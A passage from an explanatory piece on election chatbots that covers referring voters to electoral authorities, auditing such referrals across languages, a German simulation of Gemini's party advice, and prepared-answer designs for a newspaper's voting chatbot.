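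In 2024, Democracy Reporting International recommended a simpler solution, in which chatbots stop giving information about voting procedures and send people to the electoral authorities instead. This is hard to dispute for registration deadlines and polling dates, because an official body publishes the one correct answer and a chatbot's paraphrase adds little except the chance of an error. For the longer term, the organisation suggests that companies could take the information directly from the authorities' systems.

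Even when a model is supposed to refer users elsewhere instead of answering, auditors need to test it in every language. In May 2024, Copilot referred all questions in English and Portuguese to a search engine but kept answering many in other languages. An auditor who checked only English would have concluded that the safeguard worked. Auditors also need to check the links, because an official page may not exist in the voter's language.

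Party positions are harder to handle this way, since no authority publishes a neutral summary of what every party wants. Voting advice applications provide something similar, but Atkinson and Saproza point out that the people who use them most are young, highly educated and already interested in politics. In their German simulation, following Gemini's advice would have helped people with little education or interest in politics more than others. It would have left just over 10% of all respondents with a party further from their views than the one they had voted for. The simulation covered only three policy issues, so it doesn't justify trusting chatbots with voting advice, but it does suggest that refusing to discuss parties disadvantages people who won't use a voting advice application.

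One compromise is to have people write the answers, as with the specialised voting chatbot mentioned in IO+'s *AI knows who you should vote for*. The software then only has to match each question to the right prepared answer, which is much easier to test than free text. But editors have to write and translate each answer, and readers will ask questions nobody prepared for.

Giving the model party programmes is more flexible but less safe, because models can misread good documents, as happened with the German election tools. A newspaper with limited money could sensibly link to the authorities for voting procedures, use prepared answers for the most common questions about parties, and let the model answer the rest only in languages where it did well on the full test. Given the invented results above, the newspaper would launch in German, add documents and retest before deciding on Lithuanian,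 and offer Maltese readers prepared answers in Maltese.
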